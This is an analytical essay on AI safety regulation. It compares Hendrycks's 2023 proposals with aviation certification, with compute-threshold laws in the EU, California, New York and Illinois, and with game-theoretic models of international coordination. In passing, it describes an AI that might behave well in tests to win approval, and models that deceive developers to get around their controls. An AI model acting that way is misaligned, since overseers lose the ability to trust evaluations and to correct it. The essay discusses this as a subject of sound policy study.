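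### Approval before release, as in aviation

The paper's most developed legal model is aviation regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before the aircraft enters service, and Hendrycks wants governments to apply "similar protocols" to AI research. He gives few details of the FAA's approval procedure, but the agency's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases.

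The manufacturer first applies to the FAA and briefs it on the proposed aircraft. The FAA then establishes the "certification basis", the set of regulations that the design must satisfy, and can issue special conditions. For each regulation, the manufacturer proposes tests, analyses, inspections or simulations to show compliance, and the FAA decides whether they are technically sound. The agency audits the factory's quality controls, inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests. If everything is in order, it issues a type certificate for the design. Finally, it issues a production certificate, which allows mass production.

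This procedure has all five elements. It binds the manufacturer, a new design triggers it, the manufacturer must prove compliance, the FAA checks, and a design that fails gets no certificate. It also deals with the timing problem, because the FAA turns a general demand for safety into specific requirements before the aircraft carries passengers.

Hendrycks supports the comparison with a 95 percent fall in American commercial aviation deaths over 20 years. This is weaker evidence for approval than it seems, because American officials were certifying aircraft long before those 20 years. He also credits the FAA for regularly updating its regulations with lessons learned, which is more plausible, but many of those lessons came from crashes. He quotes the saying that aviation regulations "are written in blood" and insists that AI regulation must come before the disaster, so AI regulators would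 lack much of the experience that made flying safe.

Testing is another difficulty. Hendrycks thinks an advanced AI, unlike an aircraft, might behave well in tests to win approval. An AI regulator would therefore need inspection tools of the kind he describes, as well as tests of behavior.

Approval is also slow and needs a large staff. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, the agency's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, and certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years. Hendrycks and colleagues might consider such a delay an advantage, since the ideal in their *Overview* is years of testing and adjustment before work on the next generation of AI begins. But a country that imposed the delay alone would accept the competitive disadvantage that the selection argument describes.

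The FAA's record includes a failure that closely fits the argument. The Center for AI Safety's online summary of the *Overview* cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of putting profit before safety. Yet the FAA had spent about five years certifying that aircraft, and its experts had flown tests of the flight control system, including MCAS, the software later implicated in both crashes. The FAA also delegates some checks to qualified organizations, and Congress has repeatedly told it to delegate more, though the agency denies that companies have ever certified themselves. Even so, naming an inspector in law does not ensure that the inspector will resist commercial pressure or know enough to find the fault.

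In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more detailed version of the aviation model in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It would require the most capable models to be tested by a qualified third party, which could be a government agency or a government-authorized private organization. If the assessment found unacceptable risks, the government could block or deter the model's release. Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk and engage an independent evaluator. A government agency could seek fines and, in one version, bar further releases until a developer corrected its violations.

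This proposal comes from Anthropic, a company the law would bind. Its weak point is verification because, as Anthropic concedes, a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's competing plan, which gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure danger. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asked who would set the criteria for safety and who would apply them. Aviation regulators settle the first question for every design through its certification basis, but AI regulators have nothing as established to use.

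The American government has moved in this direction without a statute creating an approval system. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. LawAI criticized officials for relying on legal powers not designed for frontier AI, and discussed a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as a possible replacement.

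### Research, rights and the end of competition

Hendrycks ends the paper with three suggestions, of which safety research has been the easiest to advance. In TIME, Hendrycks said that it should progress as quickly as AI capabilities research, and that governments should pay for it because the market offers few incentives. Funding research places no requirements on companies, so governments could act without settling most of the five elements.

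Governments quickly adopted the recommendation to fund AI safety research, though not on the scale Hendrycks wanted. A June 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reported that the Biden administration's new research plan called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Britain committed an initial £100 million to an AI taskforce in 2023 and turned it into an AI Safety Institute that November, the same month the United States announced its own institute. The British sum was far less than one percent of the $93.5 billion in corporate AI investment Hendrycks had cited for 2021.

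Hendrycks advises against giving AI systems rights "for the next several decades", so that humans keep control over which systems spread. Governments can mostly comply by doing nothing, since AI systems have no legal rights by default, and some American states have passed laws to keep it that way. Hendrycks does not say what would end the waiting period. He also advises developers not to build AI systems that can suffer. This would be difficult to enforce because scientists have no agreed test for suffering in a machine.

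Finally, Hendrycks urges the corporations and nations that develop AI to cooperate closely enough to "extinguish competitive pressures". He does not say what each should do, what event would trigger a duty, who would check compliance, or what would happen to those who refuse. The proposal is also too open-ended to work as a legal standard. A court can decide whether a driver's speed was reasonable because the driver controls the speed, but competitive pressure depends on what all the rivals do, and a company that slows down alone may only put itself under more of it.

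Hendrycks cites cases of rivals cooperating, including treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These treaties restricted particular weapons and activities, but the signatories remained rivals. The treaties are therefore good evidence that competitors can agree on limits, though much weaker evidence that they can stop competing. Later drafters of AI treaties had to decide which activities to limit and how to verify compliance.

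### The June *Overview* and the Center's list

Hendrycks and colleagues were more specific three months later. Their *Overview* proposes six remedies for the AI race. The one on safety regulation suggests barring companies from selling products that lack certain safety measures. It also calls for independently staffed regulators who do not rely on large companies for expertise, and for rules that favor companies with higher safety standards over those with "more resources and better attorneys". These rules are the most direct legal answer the 2023 texts give to the selection argument, because they would make safer systems more likely to spread. The *Overview* does not say which safety measures the law should require.

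The other five remedies vary more. Companies would have to justify and report the data they use, including how and why they collected it. Humans would keep control of key decisions, especially the decision to launch nuclear weapons. AI could help detect intruders in computer networks. Countries would coordinate through informal agreements, standards or treaties, preferably with "robust verification and enforcement mechanisms", which the *Overview* does not describe. Governments might eventually need to control general-purpose AI directly, for instance through a joint project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

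Two other suggestions in the Center for AI Safety's summary are relevant to competition, although they appear under different headings. One is that AI systems should not pursue open-ended goals autonomously or oversee critical infrastructure unless they have been proven safe. That would apply to the agent in Hendrycks's story, which gets a vague assignment and access to the company's bank account. The other is that AI companies should devote a large share of their resources to safety research, "for example 30% of all research staff". A regulator could audit that number more easily than most of what Hendrycks proposed, but the Center offered it as advice to companies.

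The March paper contains no compute threshold. The Center's summary mentions "compute monitoring" as a way of keeping dangerous AI away from malicious users, but it gives no figure and does not include monitoring among the remedies for competition.

In early June the Center for AI Safety also published *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page list of other people's proposals. It supports legal liability for AI harms, closer regulatory scrutiny of how companies develop AI, and human oversight of automated systems. The first two proposals come from the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with AI's present effects on society, and the third comes from the European Union's draft AI Act. The Center hoped to build a coalition with researchers who worried more about bias than extinction. That may explain why the list contains so little about competition,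 though it does argue that stricter oversight of training data would slow AI development.

Of the proposed remedies, liability is the closest to ready for law, because courts already handle claims for damages. Developers would pay for the harm their systems cause. The summary of the *Overview* favors strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the developer was careless. This could make harmful systems more expensive to sell and so change what competition rewards. Liability works less well when the harm comes from thousands of companies replacing workers with AI or handing decisions over to it, because victims cannot easily trace their losses to one defendant. It also would not help after a catastrophe that left no courts to hear claims.

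A reader of the June newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a heavy tax on work that AI does alone, but not on AI that helps people work. This remedy was aimed more directly at selection, though the reader called it "half-baked". Someone who replied in support noted that American companies typically lower their tax bills when they automate a job. The tax would need a workable definition of AI labor, but tax agencies already know how to collect taxes and penalize those who don't pay.

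### The remedies compared

The table shows which of the five elements each 2023 proposal specifies. A dash means the proposal does not specify that element. Some entries are inferred from the model a proposal relies on, such as the courts in a liability system.

| Remedy | Who is bound | Trigger | What must be done | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral parliament | — | — | Balance several moral theories | — | — |
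| Artificial conscience | — | An agent considers an action | Block immoral actions | — | — |
| Automated inspection | — | — | Search for harmful functions | Other AI systems | — |
| AI Leviathan | AI agents | One agent seeks to dominate | Resist it together | Cooperating AIs and humans | The others overpower the agent |
| Aviation-style approval | Developers | A new system | Prove it safe before release | A government agency | No release |
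| Safety research | — | — | Fund and conduct it | — | — |
| No rights for AIs | Governments | — | Withhold rights for decades | — | — |
| End to competitive pressure | — | — | Cooperate | — | — |
| Safety regulation | Companies | Sale of a product | Include safety measures | Independent regulators | No sale |
| Data documentation | Companies | Training or deployment | Justify and report data sources | — | — |
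| Human oversight | Users of high-risk AI; nuclear states | An important decision | Keep a human able to override | — | — |
| Cyberdefense | — | — | Use AI to detect attacks | — | — |
| International coordination | States | — | Keep to high safety standards | — | — |
| Public control of AI | States | — | Develop advanced AI jointly | — | — |
| Liability | Developers | Harm | Compensate victims | Courts | Damages |
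| Regulatory scrutiny | Developers | Any stage of development | Answer for data and design | Regulators | — |

Only approval, safety regulation, liability and the Leviathan fill every column, and the Leviathan is not a legal proposal. Technical research and the appeal to end competitive pressure are among the emptiest rows, for different reasons. Researchers can work on an artificial conscience without any law, but rivals would have to act together to end competition, and the appeal leaves out the elements that would let them trust one another.

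### How much detail a warning needs

In Hendrycks's defense, a paper written to alert the public to a problem need not draft bills. Legislatures have staff to write them, and agencies can fill in technical details later, as the FAA does for each new aircraft. Early detail can also be wrong. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how AI's dangers would appear or how best to test for them. He thought laws written then might impose pointless requirements and miss the most important dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws first.

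This defense works well for the aviation proposal. Hendrycks pointed to an existing institution, so a legislator could study how the FAA decides who checks a product and what happens if it is unsafe. The defense works less well for the proposal to end competitive pressure, because no existing institution does anything similar. Legislators would have had to devise the central mechanism themselves, and Hendrycks had argued that they too were under pressure to compete.

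The missing details matter more because Hendrycks insists on acting early. If regulation must come before a disaster, somebody has to choose the trigger and the tests while the evidence is still poor. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues tried to do this for the narrower problem of dangerous individual models, and they offered a number that legislators could copy. Hendrycks had described a broader problem but gave legislators nothing comparable to start from.

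## Compute thresholds and how they became law

Legislators did copy the compute threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. A threshold of 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP has since appeared in an American executive order, a European regulation, a bill that California's governor vetoed, and the laws of California and New York. These measures attached very different duties to similar thresholds.

### Counting operations

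A developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

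6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta used nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to train its model, and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. A model with the same number of parameters would reach the European threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the American threshold after about 41 trillion.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion per token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below both thresholds despite its size.

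Compute thresholds suit lawmakers because developers must choose a model's size and the amount of training data before they rent the chips, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. Nobody knows how dangerous a model is until it exists. A numerical threshold is also less open to dispute than a word like "safe".

Finally, a high threshold exempts nearly everyone. A leading AI chip from 2023 can do about 10^15 operations per second and might manage 40 percent of that in training, so 10^26 operations would take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, so legislators could tell startups and universities that the law would not apply to them.

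California has written these advantages into law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's AI safety law in a database of AI legislation, requires the Department of Technology to review the threshold every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Outside verification is the hardest to achieve because many companies no longer publish the size of their models.

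### The first two thresholds

Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the 10^26 figure in a reporting duty as well as in its provision on foreign cloud customers. Companies developing a dual-use foundation model, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its results in safety tests. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as genomes, evidently because the drafters thought a given amount of compute was more dangerous in that field.

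The order set no penalty of its own and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law the government has used to demand information from industry. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union chose a threshold ten times lower and made it a presumption that can be challenged, whereas in American law the threshold usually settles whether a model is covered. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in this category. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold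 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Providers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents and protect the model against intruders, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires them to evaluate the model. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as one criterion for deciding which models count as general-purpose.

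These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or ask it to withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

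### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying affiliate co-sponsored, was the most demanding American AI bill to reach a governor. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure they could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and required an independent audit every year. The attorney general could have sued violators. If a violation caused death, injury or serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

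Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the threshold, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for not considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and the legislature based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. The California State Assembly's analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as very light-touch. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The new bill changed the duties much more than what triggered them. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticized, so his objection to using compute cannot have been decisive on its own.

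SB 53 has two tiers of developers. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue over $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

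Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also file incident reports, though the law sets no fine if they don't.

### New York's law before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, when the bill resembled SB 1047 more than it later did. The law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, describes a ban on deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's original text also included a $100 million threshold for compute costs and a clause about smaller models that learn from larger ones.

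Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would change it. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm DWT quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This is the usual objection to a legal standard. The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, mostly replaced standards with rules. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that most of the changes align the act with SB 53.

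The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, drops the ban on unreasonably risky models, the compute-cost test and the clause on smaller models. But it broadens the definition of a catastrophe, which now starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100.

New York is still stricter than California in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. (Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.) A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a license, but the state does not judge whether the model is safe. Large developers also fund the office that supervises them,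 which can add reporting requirements without a new statute.

Governor Hochul announced that office's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). She said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which is close to the shutdown duty in SB 1047. In November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, and large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

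RAISE takes effect on the same day, so as of December 2026 it is law but not yet in force. SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026.

Illinois followed with a similar act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start in 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). DWT considers the three state laws a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

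The table sets out the five elements of each rule for the models above its main threshold.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who is bound | Trigger | What must be done | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Companies developing dual-use foundation models | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Report training plans, security and test results | Commerce Department | No penalty in the order |
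| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | European Commission | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal or recall |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits, no unreasonably risky release | Auditors and attorney general | Up to 10% of compute cost, then 30% |
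| SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers; more duties above $500 million revenue | 10^26 operations | Framework, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| RAISE, amended (from January 1, 2027) | As in SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Framework, transparency and incident reports, registration | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to register |

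All five rows are nearly complete, which is not true of most of the 2023 remedies. The main gap is that the executive order left punishment to another law.

A company with revenue of €10 billion could face a European fine of €300 million, or 3 percent of its revenue, while the Californian maximum for one violation would be about 0.01 percent. The Californian fine is hardly a deterrent in itself, though the lawsuit and the publicity may matter more.

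### What the laws ask for and what they leave alone

The American laws mostly require developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and follow it, but the state does not set the level of safety. The state can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives companies some reason to promise less. Still, a published promise that the attorney general can enforce is stronger than the voluntary commitments of 2023, which companies could drop without telling anybody.

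John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, defends this approach. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Amodei gave much the same reason for supporting transparency laws first.

Under SB 53, developers must report stolen model weights or loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The one type of incident they must report before anyone is hurt is also the one that comes closest to the behavior Hendrycks feared. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

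SB 53 also adds whistleblower protections, but only for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents as part of their job. Companies may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must give them a way to report anonymously within the company. These protections cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the Illinois law does.

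None of the three states requires a government agency to approve a model before release, and neither does the EU for general-purpose models. Nor do the compute-based duties tell companies that use AI agents which decisions to leave to people. (Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not depend on training compute.)

The definition of catastrophe also leaves out much of the harm that the selection argument describes. California and New York count only harm from a "single incident", and the Illinois General Assembly's bill used the same words. If thousands of companies gradually hand their decisions to agents that serve people badly, there may be no single incident to report. California and New York also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which leaves out most of the military competition that worried Hendrycks.

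Legislators were not trying to reduce competition, either. A version of SB 1047 on LegiPlex declares that startups and academic researchers should have access to computing power. SB 53 lists competition among the benefits of transparency and includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The laws might still slow a race between developers.

### Is compute a good proxy?

The most common objection to compute thresholds is still the one Newsom raised in 2024, that a model's danger depends on more than the compute used to train it. The training data, the tools the model can use and the people who use it also matter. A small model trained on genomes might be more useful to a bioterrorist than a large one trained on novels.

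Like a speed limit, a compute threshold can be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. A speed limit can stop a careful driver on an empty road and still let a reckless one through in fog. Legislators accept such errors if finding out the truth in each case would take too much work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes this kind of case for compute, treating thresholds as an initial filter and discussing capability evaluations and risk estimates as alternative measures. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes that much of the criticism is reasonable, but argues that compute is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems early and give them more regulatory attention.

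This defense fits the European law better than the American ones. If the filter misses a dangerous model, the Commission can designate it anyway. California's officials have no such power, and its legislature admits in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation. There is a good case for a lower threshold in the American laws. Their duties are so light that covering a harmless model means some paperwork for its developer, while a dangerous model that the filter misses escapes nearly all oversight.

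The selection argument raises another problem for compute thresholds. Companies can make the same model more or less scrupulous just by changing its instructions, and a compute threshold cannot distinguish between the resulting agents. It can still identify the few companies whose models most agents run on, and a rule for those companies could affect every agent built on their models. The current rules require these companies to do little about how customers instruct those agents.

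### Ways around the number

Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger model's output so that it acquires similar abilities. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than one percent of the American threshold. The threshold would still cover the larger model, but a company that distilled someone else's model might escape it entirely.

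New York's lawmakers had recognized this problem. Their first version of the RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but the amendment that aligned the act with California's law removed that clause. The loophole for distilled models is therefore partly a political choice, and a legislature could close it with a similar clause.

Developers can also put computation into running a model instead of training it. A model may give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best, but none of that computation counts toward the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* acknowledges that converting between the two kinds of compute is difficult, since the rate could differ between tasks. A law could avoid the conversion by requiring developers to give models generous amounts of computation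 during testing.

SB 53 and RAISE rule out some simpler ways of staying under the compute threshold. They count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so changing the number format does not help. They also add the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, so splitting one large project into several small ones does not help either.

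A compute threshold can change what competition selects for, because it rewards developers who get the most ability out of a model just below the threshold. The reward is small at present because complying with the duties costs little compared with training a frontier model. It would grow if legislators kept the same threshold but made the duties as strict as aircraft certification.

### Aging numbers and tests of wealth

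A fixed threshold can become outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more companies cross it, including some far behind the leaders. As algorithms improve, a developer needs less compute for the same ability, so dangerous models can fall below it. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, an ability that first required 10^26 FLOP would require about 1.3 × 10^25 three years later.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought perhaps no model had reached 10^26 FLOP. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* charts models up to 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, on a scale that extends to 10^27. The European threshold is becoming outdated faster because it was set lower, and the Commission says it is under review.

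The procedures for changing the threshold vary. The Commission can amend the European threshold through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new regulation. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change the definition. New York's office will recommend updates in yearly reports starting in 2028.

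Legislators have also combined compute thresholds with financial tests. SB 1047's $100 million cost test protected small companies, but it too would have become outdated as computing got cheaper. If the price of a chip-hour fell from $2 to $1, the cost of 10^26 operations in the earlier example would drop from $140 million to $70 million, and the law would no longer cover the same model.

The revenue test in SB 53 and RAISE avoids that problem and spares companies that could not afford a compliance department. However, a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. It would have to file the basic reports but would not need a safety framework. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would cover such a laboratory by adding a test for research and development spending.

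### The federal government's unpublished framework

The Trump administration first tried to restrain the states. On December 11, 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). New York and Illinois still went ahead with their own AI laws.

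Six months later the administration began to supervise frontier models itself. Trump's June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to a Just Security analysis, the order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing, and the president would have needed a statute to create it lawfully.

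Events in the same month made the framework look less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using the company's new model, Claude Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw its two most powerful models from the market and could not restore them until July 1. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval by the end of June.

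Critics with quite different politics concluded that the framework is not really voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary system of preapproval. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter reported a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in individual companies without clear rules.

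This is closer to Hendrycks's aviation model than anything the states have enacted, because the government can delay an AI system's public release. But the FAA tells manufacturers which requirements their aircraft must meet, while the administration finished its AI framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Outsiders therefore cannot say exactly which AI models the framework covers, what the government tests for or what counts as passing. A compute threshold is a crude trigger for regulation, but developers can read it in the law.

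Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. Besides the bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deployment, and would fine those who refuse at least $1 million a day. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before the next one convenes in January 2027.

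## International coordination to reduce competitive pressure

Hendrycks's appeal to end competitive pressure depends on coordination between nations as well as between companies. Coordination can take at least four forms, and most of what governments have agreed to so far is the weakest form.

### Four kinds of coordination

A shared declaration states what governments believe or intend. Under common standards, several countries apply the same safety rules to their own companies, which continue to compete. A binding limit forbids an activity, such as training a model above a certain amount of compute. A joint project replaces rival developers with one international laboratory, the only one allowed to do the most advanced work.

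A simple example shows which of these would change a country's decision. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to race for the most powerful AI or hold back. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, A gets 2 more points by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

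If A and B only declare that they will hold back, the numbers stay the same and each still gains by breaking its word.

Common standards make the race itself safer, so racing together might be worth 3 points to each country instead of 2, but each would still do better by racing than by holding back. A standard changes that decision only if a country loses something by ignoring it. If trade restrictions took 3 points from a country that ignored the standard, racing alone would bring 5 points instead of 8, and each country would do better to hold back as long as the other did.

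With a binding limit, the main sanction is that the other side stops holding back, since no authority stands above states to punish them. If A catches B cheating early enough, A races too and both get 2. If p is the chance of catching it in time, cheating is worth:

2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p

This is less than 6 when p is above one third, so inspectors do not have to catch every attempt. But the required chance of detection depends heavily on the value of winning. If leaders think that winning alone is worth 20, because it would let them dominate the world, cheating is worth 20 − 18p and inspectors must catch more than 78 percent of attempts. Common standards also raise the required chance, because they make the race safer and returning to it a weaker threat. If the race is worth 3 instead of 2, the required chance in the original example rises from 33 to 40 percent.

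A joint project changes the payoffs most, because A and B share whatever it produces and neither gains from the other's caution. Either could still run a secret project, so the problem of detection remains. Whoever governs the only advanced laboratory would also have a great deal of power.

If a country that races alone is quite likely to lose control of its own AI, racing alone may be worth only 5. In that case the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each country does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race only if its rival races. Each side then mainly needs to believe that the other will hold back, and even a declaration can help if it is credible.

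Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take roughly this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because humanity could lose control of it whoever wins. Judging by what China says and does in public, they doubt it is racing yet, and they worry that American talk of a race could push it into one. President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", implies a prize closer to 20 than to 5.

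### What inspectors would have to find

A limit on training is stable only if each side can discover a forbidden training run before it produces a decisive advantage. Each side must be able to find undeclared collections of chips and check what declared chips are doing, since a data center can serve customers one week and train a new model the next.

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, were optimistic about this because advanced training needs large amounts of specialized hardware that ordinary consumers do not use, and they thought only a few data centers were powerful enough. That is true of the largest training runs, but less so at their proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, one hundredth of the American threshold. At the chip speeds and prices in the earlier estimate, a run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours and costs $1.4 million. A thousand chips could finish it in a month,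 so inspectors would have to track many fairly small sites.

AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. They expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, a compute limit would only delay superintelligence, and enforcers would have to keep lowering the limit or start inspecting research as well as chips.

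An inspector who can see how a laboratory trains its models may be able to steal the method, so a government may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply.

### What states have agreed

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks and meet again. Getting the United States and China to sign the same text was an achievement, but the declaration did not require either government to restrain its AI companies.

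Later summits moved further from setting limits. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, also relied on voluntary commitments.

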